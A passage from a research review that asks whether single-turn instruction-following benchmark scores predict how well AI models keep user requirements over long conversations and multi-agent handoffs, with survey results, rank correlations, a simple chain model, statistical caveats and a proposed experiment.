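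The tasks also differ. A ComplexIF conversation develops one piece of work, so the model can use the previous version as a template. In SEQUOR, the user asks a new question every turn. An assistant revising one supplier notice over several messages is closer to ComplexIF, while one writing to 50 suppliers in a row is closer to SEQUOR and might gradually start to exceed the 150-word limit.

ComplexIF's constraints are also so hard that the average model breaks most of them. If a model already can't place a keyword at an exact position, a longer conversation can't make it do much worse. The models differ too, since SEQUOR tested mainly open-weight models, some with only four billion parameters, whereas ComplexIF included several frontier models.

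Some of the decline in SEQUOR may come from models losing the constraint rather than disobeying it. When a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest turns, and the constraint could disappear with them, much as a rule can be lost in a summary. That doesn't explain the decline in conversations with random changes, where every active constraint had appeared within the previous 15 turns and accuracy still fell by 27%.

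### Rules for coding agents

An agent's instructions can come from several places at once. Harness-IF, by Huang and colleagues, gives coding agents 60 multi-turn tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. The rules may appear in the system prompt, a project file, a tool description, a reusable set of instructions called a skill, or the user's messages. The 12 models tested followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules.

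Agents would have followed some of these rules without being told to, so Huang and colleagues separately scored rules that oppose an agent's default behaviour, such as a ban on creating an extra documentation file. They identified some defaults by rerunning tasks without the rule on nine models and requiring at least five to behave alike. These reruns supplied the labels for 44% of the verdicts on rules that oppose the default.

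Every model did worse on these rules, but the ranking barely changed. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first, and three pairs of adjacent models swapped places. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.98. Default compliance therefore had little effect on which models ranked higher.

The ranking itself is imprecise. A language model took part in about 87% of the verdicts, and when a different model judged a sample of 116, the two agreed on only 62%. When the same agent repeated the same job three times, its best and worst scores were 15.6 points apart on average, more than the 13.7 points between the best and worst models overall. Averaging over 60 jobs reduces this variation, but Huang and colleagues still can't reliably separate any model from the one ranked next to it.

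Meeting most of the rules is much easier than meeting all of them. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 coding tasks with an average of 33 checks each. The models passed 80% to 86% of the checks but passed every check in only 10% to 28% of tasks. If failures were independent, even the best model would pass every check in less than 1% of tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks.

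For most models, with the exception of Claude Opus 4.5, perfect results became rarer as interaction turns increased. Longer jobs may also be harder, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the other models forgot their instructions.

These benchmarks check an agent's actions as well as its final output, while IFEval can check only the output. *The Compliance Gap*, a single-author preprint on older models, describes an extreme case in which agents given the default wording never opened files one by one as instructed, even when they had agreed to.

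### Do the models keep their order?

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of single-turn scores with performance in conversation. They ran seven open-weight models on both IFBench and the program-checked half of ComplexIF. The models ranked in largely the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for the IFBench metric most like their own and at least 0.93 for the other three. IFEval and ComplexBench, which are both single-turn tests, agree about as closely. But each model's ComplexIF score was only 46% to 67% of its IFBench score.

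ComplexIF takes its constraints from IFBench, so the result doesn't show that scores carry over to new kinds of rules. The comparison also covers only seven models. The three weakest came in the same order on both tests, but the top four all changed places, and the rank correlation among those four is zero. Their IFBench scores are close enough that chance could explain the changes. IFBench therefore separated the weaker models from the stronger ones but didn't help in choosing among the strongest.

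In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of conversation more carefully by asking ten models the same questions alone and after up to seven earlier messages on related topics. A judge compared each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. The rank correlation between the two settings, calculated from their results, is 0.98. But this test measures the general quality of answers and doesn't check whether they meet constraints.

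In SEQUOR, as in ComplexIF, a model other than the one being tested wrote the earlier replies. When Graf and colleagues used a weaker model to write them, the scores changed but the ranking usually didn't. Using another model's replies could therefore explain some of the decline in SEQUOR, but this doesn't imply that the models' ranking would change.

SEQUOR could directly test whether single-turn rankings carry over to long conversations, because the first turn of each conversation is a single-turn test. Canaverde and colleagues focus on how far accuracy fell rather than on how the models ranked. When the constraints changed at random, accuracy fell by 9% for one model and by more than 27% for others, so the ranking may have changed.

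Model rankings were less stable in a safety test. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) compared models on isolated requests and in continuing conversations, and found a correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of rankings. One model rose from sixth place to first, and another fell from third to eighth.

There is even less evidence for coding agents. Four models appear in both Harness-IF and Vasileva's single-turn evaluation. Of these, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rank in the top two in both, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 in the bottom two, but the order within each pair is reversed. The rank correlation is 0.6, which could easily arise by chance with four models. Missing answer tags also lowered Gemini's and Kimi's single-turn scores.

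| Tests compared | Models | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints in one message and in a conversation | 7 | 0.82 | Xu and colleagues |
| Answer quality alone and in a conversation | 10 | 0.98 | Calculated from Graf and colleagues |
| Constraints in one message and rules for coding agents | 4 | 0.60 | Calculated from Vasileva and Huang and colleagues |
| Rules in coding jobs and in other office work | 12 | 0.76 | Calculated from Huang and colleagues |
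| Rules in two coding tools, Claude Code and Kilo | 8 | 0.74 | Calculated from Ding and colleagues |

The last two rows compare agent tests with each other. In Harness-IF, Gemini 3.1 Pro came ninth in coding but fourth in a smaller, differently scored set of tasks from fields such as customer support and finance. In OctoBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third in Claude Code and seventh in Kilo. The overall averages are close to the Claude Code results, which suggests that Kilo had far fewer tasks, so some of this difference may be chance.

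Longer tests can also rank the same two models differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro met every constraint in 48.4% of ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, compared with 26.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Harness-IF, where the models worked as coding agents, Claude followed 82.5% of the rules and Gemini followed 75.4%. No single-turn score could predict both rankings, so a company needs to know which kind of work it wants to predict performance on.

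Even within conversations, following instructions involves several skills. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) ranked 22 models on six of them. The ranking for keeping up with changing constraints correlated at only 0.47 to 0.64 with the rankings for four of the other five skills. A model that is good at remembering an old detail may therefore be worse at noticing when the user changes a rule.

### Predicting the loss

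A single-turn score may identify which model will do best in a conversation but not which will deteriorate most. Graf and colleagues also had the judge compare each model's answer in a conversation with its answer to the same question asked alone. The answer in the conversation won between 34.0% and 53.2% of the time, depending on the model, so nearly every model did worse in conversation.

The rank correlation between this win rate and the single-turn score, calculated from their results, is 0.39. With only ten models, that is too weak to distinguish from no relationship. GPT-5 Chat had the highest single-turn score, but its answers in conversation won only 40.2% of these comparisons. Qwen 3 8B ranked seventh on the single-turn test and was the only model whose answers in conversation won more than half.

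Training can also move the two abilities in opposite directions. When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 10,000 synthetic conversations, its conversation score rose from 10.0 to 24.1, while its IFEval score fell from 81.3% to 76.7%. Another method, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, improved its conversations and left its IFEval score almost unchanged. A developer could therefore make a model better at long conversations without raising its IFEval score.

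## Can a single-turn score forecast losses over several handoffs?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that scores models on an instruction-following benchmark and then measures how many requirements the same models keep over several handoffs. Two studies come close. One measures how well models pass messages to each other over a single handoff and compares this with their scores on other kinds of benchmark. The other gives several models the same handoff and compares their results with those they achieve from the full history. Any conclusion beyond these findings is an inference from studies with other aims.

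### Sixteen models writing for each other

In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a structured message survives when one model puts it into words and another reads it. The writer received an arithmetic expression, such as (*A* + *B*) × 3, and had to turn it into a word problem without mathematical symbols. The reader saw only the word problem and had to recover the expression. A program checked whether the recovered expression was equivalent to the original. Sixteen models took both roles in every combination, on 2,450 expressions with two to eight operations.

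An expression can get lost in a similar way to a user's requirement. A word problem that is vague about which sum comes first is like a brief that mentions a customs note without saying which suppliers need one.

A model's writing score is the share of its expressions that readers recovered, averaged over all 16 readers. Its reading score is the share of writers' expressions that it recovered, averaged over all 16 writers. Suau and colleagues compared both scores with published results on nine benchmarks. Reading scores had a correlation of 0.98 with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 0.93 to 0.95 with tests of coding and reasoning. Writing scores correlated less strongly with the benchmarks, at 0.47 to 0.89. The benchmarks named in the main text test knowledge, coding and reasoning, so it remains open whether IFEval would correlate better with writing scores.

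| Model | Reading score | Writing score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.8% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5% | 54.4% |
| Phi-4 | 25.5% | 25.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 19.0% |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because the reading scores include problems from very weak writers. Someone who chose a writer by its reading score would pick Gemma-3-27B over Qwen3-8B, even though Qwen3-8B is a far better writer.

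Across all 16 models, though, the two rankings mostly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.94 calculated from the published scores. The models range from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Among the four strongest models, the correlation drops to 0.6.

Which model writes and which one reads can matter more than which two models are paired. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and Gemma-3-27B read, 64.8% of the expressions survived, but only 4.4% did when the roles were swapped. The best pair was GPT-5 writing for Gemini, at 92.9%, slightly ahead of either model writing for itself.

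### Six models taking over the same work

In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave the same handoffs to different models. In each of 739 synthetic tasks, the receiving model continued work that another model had begun. They used 8 to 17 yes-or-no criteria per task to check whether the receiver kept earlier decisions, used updated facts and, in some tasks, avoided repeating finished steps. Each receiver did the tasks once with the full history and once with a structured handoff written by GPT-4.1.

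This allows a comparison that the other studies don't, between the same model's results on the same requirements with and without a handoff.

| Receiver | Criteria met, full history | Criteria met, handoff | All criteria met, full history | All criteria met, handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.5% | 92.8% | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.8% | 91.1% | 52.1% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.7% | 89.5% | 55.3% | 47.2% |
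| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 92.4% | 89.8% | 51.6% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 90.7% | 85.8% | 53.9% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 88.9% | 79.5% | 42.2% | 36.5% |

The results suggest that the average share of criteria a model meets without a handoff can predict its average after one. The models rank almost the same in both conditions (a rank correlation of 0.94, calculated from these results), and those that did better with the full history also tended to lose less.

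When models are scored by the share of tasks with every criterion met, the rank correlation falls to 0.64, and the models that did better with the full history tended to lose more. Part of this may be luck, since each of these rates has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, and a model that scored high by chance would tend to drop more. Someone who reported only one of the two measures could argue for either side, depending on which they chose.

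The study also tests only how well models work from handoffs they receive. GPT-4.1 produced every handoff, so the results don't show whether a model that does this well would also write a good brief. A long work history is also a harder test than a short IFEval prompt.

### Why a score might work

Writing a brief is partly an instruction-following task. The orchestrator has to identify each requirement, keep track of it while writing, and state it precisely. A model that often overlooks word limits in its own answers may also leave them out of a brief.

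The comparisons between strong and weak models fit this. Zeng's strong relay lost almost nothing over six handoffs, and the stronger model in Li and Wang's simulated bank lost far fewer facts than the weaker one. *The Harness Effect* (2026), a study of software that coordinates agents, found delegation to subagents reliable only with its two strongest models, which scored 0.86 and 0.85. Two others scored 0.70 and 0.58, and the fast models scored 0.42 to 0.45.

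*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) describes experiments in which a subagent read stored documents and reported to an orchestrator. When both were the same strong model, the system made no more errors than that model working alone. Across eight pairs of models, errors increased as the subagent got weaker. One important signal from the documents appeared in only 96 of 180 reports by a weaker subagent. Delegation itself may therefore add few errors if every model in the chain is strong, and any test that screens out weak models would help.

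None of these studies includes an instruction-following score, however. They show that some models are better at delegated work, but not whether IFEval scores would have predicted which ones.

### Why it might fail

A model can understand a requirement and still fail to preserve it in a brief. Sun and colleagues counted only cases in which the reviewer had recognised the blocking condition, so every model would have scored full marks on a test of recognition. Yet the share of damaged handoffs ranged from 0% to 97.2%, depending on the situation in which the model wrote them. The effect remained when any one of the six model configurations was left out of the analysis. A benchmark can't measure how models behave in these situations unless it includes them.

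The best models may also score too similarly for a benchmark to distinguish them. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask before acting, ten models followed explicitly stated rules with 97.3% to 100% accuracy. The differences between them appeared when the user had left the limits of the models' authority unclear.

A benchmark score describes one model, but the result of delegation depends on at least two. Stojanovska and colleagues give an example in which a subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator put the year at 2022 and treated the subagent's answer as wrong. No score for the subagent could have predicted this, because the error was the orchestrator's. They also point out that training against such problems would have to work across different pairings of orchestrator and subagent.

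### A simple model of a chain

A little arithmetic shows how a model with the better single-turn score could end up with the worse result. The formula is the author's own simplification, and its example numbers are invented. It extends the earlier formula for default compliance to several handoffs:

*P* = *t*ʰ × *q* + (1 − *t*ʰ) × *b*.

*P* is the chance that the final result satisfies a requirement, and *h* is the number of handoffs. Each handoff has a chance *t* of passing the requirement on as binding. The last model complies with probability *q* if the requirement reaches it and with probability *b* (default compliance) if it doesn't.

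Suppose *b* is 0.2, and Models A and B each fill every role in their own chain. Model A obeys requirements more often than Model B (*q* = 0.95 versus 0.85) but passes them on less often (*t* = 0.80 versus 0.97).

| Handoffs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

A single-turn benchmark measures the top row, so someone choosing by its score would pick A. But B is slightly ahead after one handoff and 21 points ahead after three.

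The ranking changes only because the models differ in *t*. If both had the same *t*, A would stay ahead in a chain of any length, although its lead would shrink. A smaller difference in *t* can overturn a lead in *q* when the chain is longer. To stay ahead of B, A would need a *t* of at least 0.84 with one handoff and 0.92 with three.

Default compliance matters just as much. With three handoffs, A would still do better if *b* were above about 0.72. A single-turn score might therefore be a good guide for the ban on prices, since most delivery notices would leave prices out anyway, but a poor one for the customs note.

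Different models can also fill different roles. If B handles the three handoffs and A writes the final notice, the chance of success is 0.88, higher than either model achieves alone. With the roles reversed, it is 0.53.

### Where the evidence contradicts the model

The formula applies the same risk of loss to every handoff, but the first rewrite and any merging of messages tend to lose more requirements than simple forwarding does.

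The formula also treats *b* as fixed, which is probably its worst mistake. Three of the summarising procedures that Sun and colleagues tried damaged every handoff. According to the formula, agents should have behaved the same way in all three, because the requirement never arrived intact. But they chose a forbidden action in 54.2%, 79.2% and 83.3% of cases. A damaged brief can do more harm than one that omits the requirement, for example if it describes approval as a formality.

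A requirement may also remain in the text without influencing the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use a measure called effective retention, which has the same form as the formula solved for *t*ʰ:

*t*ʰ = (*P* − *b*) / (*q* − *b*).

With the compliance rates given earlier for gpt-oss-120b's tool-use sessions, this comes to about 28%, although the summaries still contained 36.3% of the constraints. Some of those constraints apparently had little effect.

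Other assumptions make the formula too pessimistic. One is that no one goes back to the user's request, so a lost requirement stays lost. Another is that *q* stays constant, although a clear brief can make a requirement easier to obey than it was in a long conversation.

### What happens when scores are close together

Suppose that single-turn scores really do predict retention, with a correlation of 0.7 across all models. A company choosing among the best few would see a much weaker relationship. If *u* is the spread of their scores (the standard deviation) as a share of the spread among all models, the correlation becomes

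*r*′ = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²).

If the correlation between score and retention is *r* = 0.7 across all models, and the standard deviation of scores within a narrower group is *u* = 0.3 times that of the full set, the correlation within the group is about 0.28. Retention in the group still varies for reasons unrelated to the score, but the scores differ too little to explain much of that variation. This calculation assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter at every score.

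Measurement error weakens the correlation further. When top models differ by a point or two on IFEval, much of the difference may come from the choice of prompts. If such noise made up half of the variation in scores, the correlation would fall from 0.28 to about 0.20.

A weak correlation among leading models is therefore compatible with a strong one overall. Conversely, adding a few tiny models to a comparison can produce a high correlation that is little help in choosing between good models, as the drop from 0.94 to 0.6 among Suau and colleagues' models suggests.

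### How many models would it take?

A correlation from a small number of models is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval converts the correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models, and converts the two results back. With 14 models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.81. Such a result would fit both no relationship and a very strong one.

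Published comparisons often include fewer models. The correlation of 0.82 between IFBench and ComplexIF is based on seven models in Xu and colleagues' study, so its interval is roughly 0.18 to 0.97. Suau and colleagues required at least seven published scores per benchmark. If their lowest correlation for writing, 0.47, is based on seven models, its interval is roughly −0.44 to 0.90.

A single model can also change the correlation. *OrchBench* (2026) uses simulation to score plans for dividing work among agents, then compares those scores with the quality of real results. The correlation was 0.816, and it rose to 0.949 without GLM-5.1.

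A study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and nearly 100 for a correlation of 0.28, probably more than the number of leading models in use at any one time. Models from one family also tend to resemble each other, so a panel like the one Suau and colleagues used, with six versions of Qwen3, provides less information than the same number of unrelated models would.

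### Is it instruction following or general ability?

Large, well-trained models tend to do better at almost everything, so IFEval scores could correlate with retention even if instruction following contributed nothing to it. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading ability in the same way, because both increase with age.

The standard remedy is a partial correlation, which asks whether two things are still related among models of equal general ability. If *x* is the instruction-following score, *y* is retention and *g* is general ability, it is

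(*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝑔 × *r*ᵧ𝑔) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝑔²) × (1 − *r*ᵧ𝑔²)).

Suppose general ability correlates at 0.8 with the instruction-following score and at 0.75 with retention. Those two correlations alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 between the score and retention. The partial correlation, controlling for general ability, would therefore be zero if the observed correlation were 0.6 and about 0.25 if it were 0.7.

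This worry is realistic because MMLU, which contains no writing constraints, correlated at 0.98 with how well models read each other's word problems. A company that only wants to pick a good orchestrator may not care why a benchmark works, but then it should use whichever benchmark predicts best, which might be a test of general knowledge.

A training experiment would be a cleaner test than a statistical analysis. Researchers could train a copy of a model on extra writing constraints and check that its knowledge and reasoning scores stay about the same. If the copy loses fewer requirements in its briefs than the original, better instruction following is a plausible cause.

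Suau and colleagues' training experiment shows why general ability may not be the only factor. After training on about 3,600 examples, even the smallest Qwen3 model wrote word problems that readers decoded more often than ones written by Gemini 3.1 Pro without that training. The examples closely resembled the test, so the model learned a narrow skill, but writing briefs for a particular kind of work may also be a narrow skill.

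### An experiment that could decide

A convincing experiment would follow the same requirements through a direct request, the brief and the final result. About 30 models would be enough to detect a moderate correlation. They should include a large group with similar top scores, since companies choose between those models.

Each request would contain about five requirements, like the supplier notice. The models would work on each request under four conditions, adapted from the design that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used for compaction.

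| Condition | What the last model sees | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The user's full request | Single-turn compliance |
| Delegated | The brief after one to five handoffs | Compliance at the end of the chain |
| Restated | The same brief with the exact requirement added | Compliance when told (*q*) |
| Never told | A brief for the same task without the requirement | Default compliance (*b*) |

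Each model should write briefs for several others and work from several others' briefs. This distinguishes models that write poor briefs from models that ignore good ones. In longer chains, the model that writes the first brief should also handle the intermediate handoffs, with a fresh context each time, so that any loss in the handoffs can be traced to one model.

An experiment on handoffs may need to force models to delegate, because models that can choose may hardly ever do so. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a tool for passing subtasks to each other. When the models knew only each other's names, they used it between 0.02 and 0.41 times per task, depending on the benchmark. Giving them descriptions of the other models changed how often they chose the most suitable one, with rates ranging from 7.5% to 29.5%, but had no detectable effect on the quality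 of the final results. An experiment that had so few handoffs and scored only the final results would probably miss any lost requirements.

The model that delegates should first do some work, such as looking up an order, so that the requirements are mixed with other information. Otherwise, strong models may lose too few requirements to show any differences that a score could predict.

An audit should cover every brief. Graders who don't know which model wrote a brief should use precise definitions to mark each requirement as intact, softened or missing. When Sun and colleagues had five models judge 240 handoffs, the majority agreed with the original scoring 93% of the time on whether a condition still restricted action, but only 65% of the time on whether the handoff still named who was responsible. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which studies summaries that agents write during long tasks, warns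 that a summary needs to do more than contain the facts. The audit should therefore also check whether each brief still identifies which claims are uncertain and what the next agent has to verify.

Each type of requirement should include the same mix of easy, medium and hard requirements, so that a difference between types doesn't simply reflect difficulty. Difficulty can be measured by how often models satisfy a requirement in a direct request, for example about 95%, 80% and 60% of the time for the three levels. The requirements should also be similar in length, position in the request and how often models satisfy them without being asked.

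Researchers should choose one score per benchmark and one measure of general ability, and record their predictions, before running the chains. IFEval alone has four accuracy scores, and testing 12 versions of benchmark scores against retention at five chain lengths would give 60 correlations, of which about three would look significant by chance. Researchers should also include a rival predictor, such as a short test in which each model writes a few briefs and someone counts the missing requirements. If this test predicts retention over long chains much better than IFEval does, there is little reason to rely on IFEval.

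### What each result would mean

The experiment could give different answers for models, types and individual requirements.

| Level | Would support using single-turn scores | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Higher scorers keep more requirements over three and five handoffs, even among models of equal general ability | The relationship disappears once general ability is fixed, or high scorers lose just as much in each handoff |
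| Types | The requirements that are hard to follow are also the ones briefs lose, and types of equal difficulty survive about equally often | Types of equal difficulty survive at very different rates, for example if briefs drop bans on actions more often than formatting rules |
| Individual requirements | A model's failures on direct requests identify which requirements its own briefs will lose | Its failures add nothing to a general list of requirements that most models lose |

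For individual requirements, researchers could pair one that is missing from a brief with one that was kept, and check whether the benchmark had rated the missing one as riskier. Guessing would be right half the time. Researchers should decide beforehand how far above 50% the accuracy must be for a warning to be useful. With thousands of requirements, even 52% could be statistically significant, but it would be too low to help anyone decide which line of a brief to check.

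If the observed correlation across 30 models were zero, the 95% interval would still reach about 0.36. This result would rule out a strong relationship across the models tested, but a company comparing two orchestrators with very different scores could still reasonably give some weight to the higher score.
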